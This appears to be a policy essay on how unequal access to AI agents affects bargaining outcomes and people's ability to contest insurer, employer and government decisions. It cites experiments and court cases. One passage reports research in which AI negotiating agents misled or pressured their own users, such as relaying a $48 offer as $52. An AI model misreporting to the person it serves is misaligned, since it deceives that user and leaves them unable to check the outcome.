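By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 Erdős problems had solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) credits many of these solutions to a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. OpenAI had not released the model that wrote them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). Epoch AI had already observed that the most impressive mathematical results came from inside AI companies, which disclosed little about how they got them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the companies' advantage came from better models and how much from larger budgets.

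Epoch AI notes in a comparison of open and closed models that leading companies hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For example, a model that finds flaws in software could help attackers, and a company may not want rivals to learn from its best system. Some restrictions are temporary. Yellow reported that Anthropic tested its first "Mythos-class" models privately for months before it released one, Fable 5, to the public in June. Epoch AI used a pre-release version of Astra for the Erdős tests. During such a period, the developer and those it selects can do things that nobody else can do, even by paying.

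People may be able to meet a high price by pooling their savings, as the 900 households did to match an investor, but pooling doesn't help if the company refuses to sell. A restriction may still protect the people it excludes. Most tenants would lose more from a wave of break-ins to their bank accounts than they would gain from owning a tool capable of such break-ins. This argument for restriction is much weaker when a company withholds a model to keep a commercial lead.

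Sharp and colleagues suggest that governments might also restrict access by allowing only weaker versions of agents to be sold abroad, just as some already limit exports of advanced chips. Such limits on agents are speculative, but they would put whole countries in the same position as the households.

### Falling prices and rising costs

The price of a given level of AI performance falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the cost of reaching the same score on science, mathematics and programming tests changed between April 2024 and November 2025. It combines the cheapest available token prices with the number of tokens that models used on the tests. For the best-value models, the cost fell by a factor of five to ten a year. At that rate, a task that cost $100 would cost $10 to $20 after one year and $1 to $4 after two. Better algorithms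 accounted for roughly a threefold fall each year, and cheaper hardware and competition accounted for the rest.

*Open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, narrow the gap further. Epoch AI compared them with the best closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if its score is not significantly worse. If it has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months.

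The true lag is probably longer, because the index leaves out models that companies haven't released and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. According to *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Even so, a lag of eight months would be short compared with the time most people take to change how they deal with a landlord or a bank. But running a large model after downloading it takes expensive hardware and some expertise, so most people would have to rent access from a company that has both.

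The newest AI capabilities are getting more expensive to use, even as older ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. About half of the measured progress on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was associated with higher spending. The share was much smaller for mathematics and programming. The upper end of the cost range is unlikely to last, because no customer can increase spending eighteenfold every year for long.

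Together, the two trends mean that a person on a fixed budget can get a better system every year and still fall further behind the frontier. Suppose she can spend $1 on a task, which today pays for the best model. At the slow end of both ranges, running the best model costs three times as much each year, and the price of a given performance falls fivefold. Next year's best model would then cost $3 per task and take about eight months to fall to $1. The following year's would cost $9 and take about 16 months. The trends may not continue, and benchmark runs differ from everyday work, but the example shows why falling prices alone don't guarantee that the gap will close.

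### Who uses AI

There is less evidence on who uses agents than on what agents cost. Sharp and colleagues say researchers still need to measure use by income and by country. They cite research showing that ChatGPT has grown rapidly in low- and middle-income countries, and suggest that this is partly because people can use it in ordinary language. But that growth may have started from a low base, and it doesn't show whether people are using a free chatbot or a paid agent.

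Companies adjust some prices by country. In India, ChatGPT Go costs 399 rupees a month, roughly half the US price, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala. Some Indian users first got the plan free for a year. Average income in India is far less than half the American average, so the discounted plan still takes a larger share of the average income there than the US plan does in America.

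Several anecdotes from software hiring suggest that price can matter even in rich countries. In LeadDev's *Your interview questions assume candidates can afford Claude Code Max* (2026), an engineering team lead recalls asking an internship applicant about the last three "skills", or reusable instructions, they had written for a coding agent. The student had written none because they couldn't afford paid tools. An engineering manager between jobs was spending $100 a month on such tools to keep up. Time was also a barrier, since a single parent with a full-time job can't practise all day as an unemployed applicant can.

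In some studies, AI helped less experienced workers most, but Sharp notes that these studies controlled for access. They show that AI can narrow differences in skill among people who have it, but not what happens when only some people do.

### When good enough is enough

A cheap system is enough when a task only requires meeting a fixed standard. If a benefits office approves every complete and truthful application, a claimant needs an agent that can fill in the form correctly, and she loses nothing if her neighbour has a better one. The same is true of translating a letter or spotting an illegal clause in a lease. Sharp and colleagues expect that a "good-enough" tier may serve for most basic uses as the gains from better models taper off. For these uses, a lag of four or even twelve months hardly matters, and falling prices will eventually bring an adequate system to almost everyone who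 can get online.

When people compete for something that not all of them can have, only their rank matters. If ten applicants want one flat and each gets an agent that writes a better application, nine will still be turned away. An applicant whose agent improves more slowly than the others' may do worse than before. Job interviews, auctions and lobbying often work this way, so even a small advantage in them can be worth paying for.

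A task that needs only a competent agent can also become one where the result depends on how good other people's agents are. A benefits office with a fixed budget might respond to many more well-written claims by demanding more evidence, and then last year's agent would no longer be good enough. The tenant's lease involves both kinds of task. She needs only a competent agent to tell her that a clause is illegal, but how much rent she pays may depend on how her agent compares with her landlord's.

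## What happens when a weaker AI agent bargains with a stronger one

Suppose the tenant and her landlord both leave the lease to AI agents, and his is the better of the two. She will probably pay more than she would if the agents were equal. It is hard to say how much more, because the landlord may have other advantages, such as an unusually nice flat or no need to hurry. An *agent-quality gap* is the part of a difference in outcome that comes from the AI alone, when the person's goods and wishes stay the same:

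gap = result with the stronger agent − result with the weaker agent.

A tenant signs a lease only once, so nobody can observe both results for the same lease. Researchers can approximate the comparison by repeating the same negotiation with different agents, or by assigning agents at random and comparing averages. Anthropic did both, with real people and real goods.

### An office market run by agents

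Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold used belongings on behalf of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave, and the answers shaped the agent's instructions. Each volunteer had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the people they represented.

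Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't learn how the markets differed until the end. People exchanged goods in only one of the all-Opus markets, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The other three markets were for comparison.

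Participants did better with Opus on most measures. The last column below gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Measure | What stays the same | Difference with Opus | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | The person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | The seller | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of 44 items that sold in both mixed markets | The item | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
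| Price when Opus sells | The item and the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when Opus buys | The item and the seller's model | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The first comparison is between each participant's results in the two mixed markets. Someone who had Haiku in one and Opus in the other offered the same belongings with the same instructions both times, so the difference can't be explained by having more to sell or being more flexible on price. Two extra deals is a lot, because the average participant took part in only about 5.4 deals in the real market (186 deals with two parties each, shared among 69 people).

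The price comparisons apply the same idea to objects. In one case, a person sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. The last two rows give separate estimates of the effects of the seller's model and the buyer's model, based on all 782 deals in the four markets. Without this separation, an Opus seller that happened to meet mostly Haiku buyers would seem better than it was. The median price was $12 and the mean was about $20, so $2.68 is roughly 13% of the mean.

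Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a larger difference of $5.55. These appear to be plain averages over whatever goods were sold, so this difference is a worse estimate of the cost of using a weaker buying agent than the $2.45 in the table.

Even the better estimates have a weakness, because only completed sales have prices, and those sales were not a random sample. If Opus agents found more eager buyers, the estimates overstate how much better they bargained. But a seller benefits from a more eager buyer as well as from better bargaining, so this affects how we explain the gap more than how much the gap matters.

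It's harder to know how far the results apply elsewhere. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading cheap goods with colleagues, and some told their agents to be nice. Both models came from the company that ran the test. Agents working for firms with a lot of money at stake might bargain harder and widen the gap, though people would presumably also supervise them more closely. Haiku users did worse than Opus users in the same market, but the experiment had no market in which everyone used Haiku, so they may have done no worse than if nobody had a better model.

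### Other models and larger sums

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already found gaps of this kind in simulated negotiations. They had nine models take turns as buyer and seller of real products, including electronics, cars and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost (an AI model's estimate), and only the buyer knew its budget. Every buyer got the same basic instructions, as did every seller.

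Zhu and colleagues estimated what a weak agent costs its user by having two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, negotiate with each other, and then replacing one copy with one of three weaker models. Compared with DeepSeek-R1 in the same role, the weaker models paid 1.1% to 2.1% more as buyers and received 6.9% to 14.1% less as sellers (9.5% less on average). A seller's profit falls by a larger percentage than its price does. If a shop buys an item for $80 and would have sold it for $100, a 9.5% lower price removes almost half of its $20 profit.

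These estimates use only the 39 cases in which every pair of models reached a deal. The average payments were above $1.2 million, so they probably depend mostly on a few expensive properties. An extra 2% would add $30 to a monthly rent of $1,500, but the results may well be different for leases.

The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points. If the same is true of real shops, a customer who pays for a better agent will gain much less than a shop that does the same.

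The weakest models also made mistakes that have little to do with bargaining skill. Qwen2.5-7B went over its user's budget 11.8% of the time, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buying agents told the seller how much they could spend, despite instructions not to, and paid more than the retail price.

Newer models still show a gap, though it is less predictable. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which the buyer knew more about demand than the seller. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 when it sold to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same company. When they swapped roles, GPT-5-mini made $680. The stronger model took a larger share in either role.

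General capability poorly predicted how well models from different companies bargained with each other. In matches among three leading models, Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 66.7% of the joint gain as the buyer, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as the seller. Qwen3-Max was good at finding contracts with a large joint gain, but it conceded most of that gain. So the tenant can't assume that an agent with high benchmark scores will get her a good rent.

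Training an agent for a particular kind of bargaining can also create a large gap. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a fairly small model acting as a seller captured 19% of the available gain before such training and 77% afterwards. A company that manages thousands of flats could afford to train an agent this way, while a tenant would probably use the general-purpose agent that came with her subscription.

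### Skill at instructing an agent

People with identical agents can still get different results if some of them give better instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write instructions for two agents, one to buy a used Toyota and one to sell it. The seller could get $18,000 for the car elsewhere and the buyer could find one for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked before submitting them. They earned a bonus of $1 for every $1,000 that their two agents won on average, which gave everyone the same goal.

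The results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. Human pairs most often split the $4,000 evenly, according to Bronevetsky (2026), who published notes on a talk by Imas. Among the agents, the text of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation in results. Participants' measured characteristics, such as personality and demographics, accounted for about 17%, even though the agents had no information about them. Imas and colleagues use the term *machine fluency* for the ability to make an agent pursue one's goals. In Bronevetsky's notes, bad instructions set strict limits, such as a maximum price, while good ones describe a whole negotiating strategy and its goals. Switching to a better AI model made little difference.

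Project Deal found almost the reverse. Which model an agent used mattered, but asking the agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether goods sold, how much sellers received or how much buyers paid. Anthropic acknowledges the tension between the two results. Differences in study design probably explain much of it.

Anthropic tested only whether participants had asked for aggression, which is a crude measure of their instructions. "Negotiate hard" adds little for a model already trying to get a good price. The instructions in *Agentic Interactions*, by contrast, could set out what to offer first, how quickly to give ground and when to walk away. Participants in Project Deal also didn't write their final instructions. Claude interviewed them and Anthropic prepared the instructions from their answers, which may have evened out differences in skill.

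A statistical adjustment may also have hidden part of the effect. Sellers who asked their agents to bargain aggressively received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. The adjustment is right if these sellers had more valuable items. But if their items were similar and they asked for more, the high asking price was part of instructing the agent well, and the adjustment removed part of the effect being measured.

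The tasks also differed. When two agents bargain over one car with a known price range, a better model may have little room to show its strengths. The office agents had to find trading partners among more than 500 listings before they could bargain.

Later simulations suggest that instructions matter when they change what an agent offers or accepts. Liang and Xu told each agent how costly delay would be and varied that cost. Buyers got about 67% of the joint gain when they were much more patient than sellers, and about 26% when sellers were much more patient. The experiment could explain only about 15% of the total variation, and patience accounted for 90% of that share. An owner can choose how patient to make her agent, regardless of what delay actually costs her.

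In *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), instructions to exploit other traders raised an agent's average weekly earnings in a simulated resale market from $20 to $33. Most of the increase came from selling items that the agents didn't have, so an honest tenant could hardly use this approach.

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested whether users gain by staying involved when an agent bargains for them. An AI model played the user, and both sides had the same model. A user who gave real guidance raised her side's payout by 13.7% on average, while one who only sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you" didn't raise it at all. About half of the gain came from an initial conversation.

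The landlord may therefore do better even if both sides have the same model, because he or his letting company has more practice using it than the tenant does. Bronevetsky expects the wording of instructions to matter less as developers train models specifically to negotiate. That would help people who write poor instructions, if they can get those models.

### Losses that people do not notice

Participants in Project Deal gave little sign of noticing that Haiku had cost them money. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being balanced. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but not significantly so. Of the 28 participants who had used each model once in the mixed markets, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results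 higher. If people couldn't tell the difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time.

The sample was too small to show that people noticed nothing. Even if 65% of people preferred what Opus got them, a survey of 28 would find a statistically significant preference only about 30% of the time. People may also be more attentive when more than a couple of dollars is at stake. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence, because they were almost identical even though the prices differed.

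This makes sense if people judge a deal by whether the price seems reasonable for the object. Both $38 and $65 can seem reasonable for a broken bike. The seller could recognise the lower price as a loss only if they knew what a better agent could have got. Anthropic's participants had an unusually good chance to find out, because they saw their results from all four markets before ranking them. The tenant sees only one lease. She can look up average rents, but not the lowest rent her landlord would have accepted.

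People usually discover that a service is bad because they are unhappy with it, but people with weak agents may be satisfied with a bad deal. A regulator who waits for complaints will receive few, since a tenant whose weak agent negotiated her rent has to suspect a problem before she can report it. Competition between agent providers won't correct the problem either if these customers see no reason to switch. If the tenant approves the rent, this shows at most that she prefers it to moving out, not that she would still approve if she knew what another agent could have achieved.

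A user may also depend on her own agent for information about the negotiation. Pan and colleagues found that agents misled or wrongly pressured their own users in 14.3% of games that included a user. One agent reported a $48 offer as $52. This behaviour was unrelated to how much the user earned, so a user could not infer from a good result that her agent had been honest.

Anthropic found the gap because it could see hundreds of deals, while each participant saw only a few. An outside organisation could find it by giving different agents the same cases, or by collecting and comparing results from thousands of users. People could use such comparisons to avoid weak agents, but a particular tenant still couldn't tell whether she had overpaid, since her landlord might have refused a lower rent from anyone.

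### Comparing unequal agents with no agents

A person with a weak agent may get a worse deal than a better agent would have got her, but still be better off than if nobody had agents. Suppose the owner of the broken bike would accept anything above $30, and the buyer would pay up to $80. Without agents, neither takes the trouble to find the other, so there is no sale. If a weak agent sells the bike for $38, the owner gains $8 and the buyer gains $42. The owner would have gained $35 if a better agent had sold it for $65, and nothing if nobody had agents.

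Project Deal gives this argument some support. Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Many of the goods might otherwise have gone unsold, though there was no agent-free market for comparison. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment with 243 people who all had access to the same AI model, groups earned the most on average when their members could delegate the bargaining to an agent. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from brokers and lawyers. For instance, agents could challenge unfair charges that people don't have time to dispute themselves.

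The argument fails if an agent accepts deals that are worse than no deal. Liang and Xu tested models bargaining against copies of themselves. The weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to reject such contracts. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the best. This problem should fade as cheap models improve, and a simple check on the final price would prevent much of it.

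A lease renewal is less favourable to the argument than the bike sale, because the tenant and landlord would probably reach a deal without any AI. The agents can save them time, but each extra dollar of rent comes from the tenant. Suppose the two would have agreed on $1,460 a month in person, but the landlord's strong agent and the tenant's weak one agree on $1,480. The tenant saves an evening and pays an extra $240 a year. She might consider that a good trade, but she can't judge it without knowing about the $240.

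A tenant can't stop her landlord from using an AI agent, so she can only choose whether to face it alone or with a weak agent of her own. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), AI agents ran a simulated business and bargained with its suppliers. Accepting a supplier's opening quote scored 0.50, the weakest of 18 models scored 0.596, and the strongest scored 0.811. A tenant who would otherwise sign whatever her landlord sent would therefore probably gain from even a mediocre agent, but a tenant who haggles well might do better on her own.

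## Individuals facing insurers, employers and agencies that decide by algorithm

A tenant can at least bargain with her landlord, but an insurer that refuses to pay for her treatment, an employer that rejects her application or a benefits office that says she owes money has usually made its decision before she hears of it. She can then only accept the decision or contest it. Automation makes such decisions much cheaper for the institution, but it does not by itself reduce the time a person spends on hold, looking for old letters and working out which form to send.

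### What it costs to contest a decision

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to pay a $400 claim, and an appeal has a 50% chance of success. On average, appealing brings in $200. If it takes ten hours that the patient values at $25 each, it costs her $250, so she expects to lose $50 by appealing and sensibly gives up, although she is in the right. If an AI agent reads the policy and drafts the letter, and her own part takes only $20 worth of time, she expects to gain $180. Contesting a decision is worthwhile when

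chance of success × amount at stake > cost of contesting.

The agent in this example changes who finds it worthwhile to appeal, without affecting the law, the facts or the chance of success.

A lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that the company's system let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of insurers. If that is true, someone who spends ten hours on an appeal spends 36,000 times as long as the insurer spent on the denial.

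Suppose the insurer wrongly denies 1,000 claims of $400 each. The table compares what it saves when 1% of patients appeal and when 60% do.

| | 1% appeal | 60% appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 10 | 600 |
| Successful appeals | 5 | 300 |
| Insurer pays after appeals | $2,000 | $120,000 |
| Insurer keeps | $398,000 | $280,000 |
| Insurer keeps if each appeal also costs it $100 to handle | $397,000 | $220,000 |

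Cheap appeals help the 300 patients who win, but the insurer still keeps most of the money. Even if all 1,000 patients appealed, the insurer would gain $100,000, because half would lose.

A fine for each denial that an appeal reverses could remove the gain. Leaving handling costs aside, the insurer breaks even when

fine = amount at stake × (1 ÷ (share who appeal × chance of success) − 1).

At a 1% appeal rate, the fine for wrongly denying a $400 claim would have to be $79,600, which no regulator is likely to impose. At a 60% appeal rate, about $933 would be enough. Widespread appeals therefore allow ordinary penalties to deter wrong denials, even though appeals alone don't deter them very well.

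This can happen even if the insurer does not deny claims on purpose. If its software has a fault but only ten patients in a thousand complain, the insurer has little reason to look for the fault. Appeals are also a poor guide to the software's overall accuracy, because nobody appeals a mistaken approval.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate leads a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need after a hospital stay by comparing them with similar past patients.

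The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and threatened to dismiss staff who departed from its "rigid criteria". They also allege that patients who won an appeal were immediately denied again, and that UnitedHealth paid the few claims that neared the end of the appeals process to keep them out of court. UnitedHealth calls the allegations unfounded and says its medical directors make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

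The court has not yet decided who is right. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim was considering a request to dismiss the case, so he had to treat the plaintiffs' factual claims as true. He ruled that federal law blocked most of the lawsuit. The claims for breach of contract survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. Patients normally have to complete four levels of appeal before they can sue, but Tunheim excused these plaintiffs because, on their account, UnitedHealth's conduct had made that virtually impossible.

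The alleged cycle of denials would make contesting much harder than in the $400 example. Suppose a patient needs 20 days of care and each successful appeal secures five. She has to win four appeals, and at even odds she has about a 6% chance of winning them all. Each appeal also takes her more effort than it takes the insurer to send another denial letter.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its developers meant it to replace physicians' judgement, but not the source code. According to a Senate investigation cited in the order, UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using nH Predict and the contractor behind it, naviHealth, in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but other changes that came with the contractor could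 also have raised the rate. By October 2026, Georgetown Law's list of major filings showed no ruling on the merits or on whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected patients.

### How rarely patients appeal

The "90% error rate" that news stories often attribute to nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs' complaint and refers to the share of *appealed* denials that were reversed, which may differ greatly from the share of all denials that were wrong. Official data show more reliably how often people appeal and win, though they don't separate decisions made with AI from other decisions.

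| Type of decision | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals at least partly successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, approval before treatment, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, admission to skilled nursing, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims after treatment, 2024 | 19% | about 0.3% | 34% |

The first row comes from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and the third from *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), both by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The second row comes from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), whose report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers 19 insurers.

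Medicare Advantage patients left about 3.6 million denials unchallenged in 2024. Those denials were probably more justified on average than the ones patients appealed, and KFF points out that some reversals may have happened because the original request lacked a document. But if patients had appealed all the unchallenged denials and won even one in five, they would have reversed over 700,000, nearly twice the roughly 380,000 that appeals did reverse.

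The 0.3% should be read differently, because many of the people who didn't appeal had nothing to gain by appealing. Lack of medical necessity made up only 5% of the reasons HealthCare.gov insurers gave for denying in-network claims. A quarter of the reasons were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and a doctor's office can sometimes fix those problems by sending a new claim.

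Skilled nursing is the most worrying case, because insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials. The AHA, which represents American hospitals, cites a companion report by the inspector general in which insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, which suggests that appealing doesn't by itself explain the 95% rate. naviHealth denied 14% of skilled nursing requests, compared with 11% when insurers reviewed requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. These figures don't show that nH Predict was at fault, because they concern admission to a facility, whereas the lawsuit is largely about when coverage ends, and because the reversal rate across all the insurers was almost as high as naviHealth's.

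Some people don't appeal because it takes effort, but many don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert. HealthCare.gov customers filed at least 5,881 of these external appeals in 2024, or about 4% of the cases they had lost with their insurer. An AI agent that only told people they could appeal might do as much good as one that wrote their appeals.

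### Applicants and Workday

A job applicant usually has fewer ways to contest a decision than a patient whose insurer denies a claim. Employers rarely have to explain a rejection or offer an appeal, and a single application matters so little that applying elsewhere usually makes more sense than disputing the result. Applying elsewhere is less useful when many employers use the same software, because the same fault can lead each of them to reject the applicant.

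Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its hiring platform and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says its customers control their own hiring.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California let the case against Workday continue on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent when its software screened applicants. In May 2025, she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed for other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

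Lack of evidence is as much an obstacle for Mobley as the effort involved. If qualified applicants have a 3% chance with each application, about 5% of them will fail 100 times in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). His rejections could be bad luck, and he can't tell without comparing himself with thousands of other applicants, whose records Workday and its customers hold. An AI agent could help him write a complaint, but only a court or regulator could make the companies give him the data.

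### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

The two best-known government cases didn't involve advanced AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, matched tax records against welfare records and averaged annual income over fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. The system treated her as having earned A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those on benefits. She then had to repay the supposed overpayment unless she could disprove it, sometimes with payslips several years old.

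Robodebt increased the number of such checks the agency carried out from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement and put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion at least, raised against about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

The average debt was about A$4,000, so an even chance of winning an appeal would have justified A$2,000 worth of effort. Many people paid anyway, partly because they assumed the government was right. Someone who thinks she has a 5% chance of winning expects to gain only A$200 by appealing. People decide whether to appeal based on how likely they think they are to win, and an official letter can lower that estimate even when the letter is wrong.

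Some people appealed and won. In several cases in 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed his rulings nor stopped the scheme, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions of that kind, so other people who got the same letter couldn't learn from them. The government conceded the point only in late 2019, in a Federal Court case that Victoria Legal Aid had brought for one woman. If AI agents had produced thousands of appeals in 2017, the government would have found them harder to ignore, but the agency could still have cancelled the debts of those who appealed and collected from everyone else.

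The Dutch tax authority accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and often demanded back a whole year's benefit over a small error or a missing document. It used a statistical model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. The data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality in this model was unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry reported on the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

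The software helped select the parents, but much of the damage came from human decisions and the law. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted that the tax authority had to reclaim the full amount. Before then, a parent with an excellent AI agent could have filed a better appeal but would probably still have lost. Making decisions easier to contest does little to help people when the courts agree with the institution.

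### Rights to explanation and human review

Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. If the exception is for a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

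The word "solely" seems to let a lender avoid the rule by having an employee glance at each score. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court had similarly found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to shut some drivers out of its app was little more than symbolic. Those drivers had the backing of a union and a campaign group, which an ordinary claimant wouldn't have.

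In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. The ruling helps everyone who asks for an explanation after her, but the dispute went through a regulator and several courts over a contract worth €120 a year, and few people would pursue a case that far for that amount.

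Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR doesn't, because it applies even if a human decides on the basis of an AI system's output. The person affected can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right depends on the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which take effect in stages. The high-risk list includes recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and the pricing of life and health insurance, but it doesn't expressly mention how private insurers handle claims. Article 86 doesn't give people a right to have the decision reconsidered.

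American rules vary by state. Since 2025, California has required a physician or another qualified health professional to make any decision that treatment isn't medically necessary, so a health insurer can't leave that decision to software. A broader Colorado law, passed in 2024, was meant to give people reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct their data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human, but the legislature postponed it before it took effect. Federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers since January 2026 to give specific reasons when they refuse to approve treatment, according to California Insider.

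A person without help can probably use the simplest of these rights. If a letter gives a specific reason and says where to appeal, she can answer it. Rights to an explanation are harder to use, because she has to suspect that software was involved, know which law applies, judge whether the explanation is complete and find a way to act on it. In the nH Predict case, lawyers for a group of patients sued in November 2023 but did not get a court order for documents about the tool's design until March 2026.

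Human review may also achieve little if the reviewer has to follow the software. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient rather than to an average, the reviewer had almost no room to disagree with the prediction. The process would then only formally meet the rule that a human must decide, and the patient would have no way of knowing that.

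### Appeals written by AI

Several services already use AI to write appeals for patients. Counterforce Health offers its tool to patients for free, and Claimable charges about $40 per appeal. At that price, the $400 claim from the earlier example is well worth contesting. KFF thinks AI may help patients and doctors appeal, but doubts that federal oversight will keep up.

There is little good evidence on how much these tools help. Claimable has advertised a success rate of about 80%, but Medicare Advantage patients who appeal win about that often overall, and people who pay for an appeal may have stronger cases than people who don't. A study that assigned agents to patients at random would avoid this problem. It should also count the patients who never appeal, since the main benefit may be that more people try.

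AI-written appeals can also harm the people who send them. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, has collected hundreds of court decisions about filings that contained citations or other material fabricated by AI. Many of these filings came from people without lawyers. A judge who finds a fabrication may stop trusting the rest of the person's case.

Hiring offers the clearest evidence of how institutions respond when AI makes applications very easy to produce. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that people were submitting about 11,000 applications a minute on LinkedIn, 45% more than a year earlier, and that employers were turning to AI screening and automated interviews to cope. The same could happen with appeals, but there is less evidence of it in health insurance so far. KFF reports that in January 2026 the US government began testing AI to decide whether traditional Medicare will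 cover certain services in six states. The trial targets services prone to fraud or abuse, so it is an example of automation spreading rather than of a reaction to AI-written appeals.

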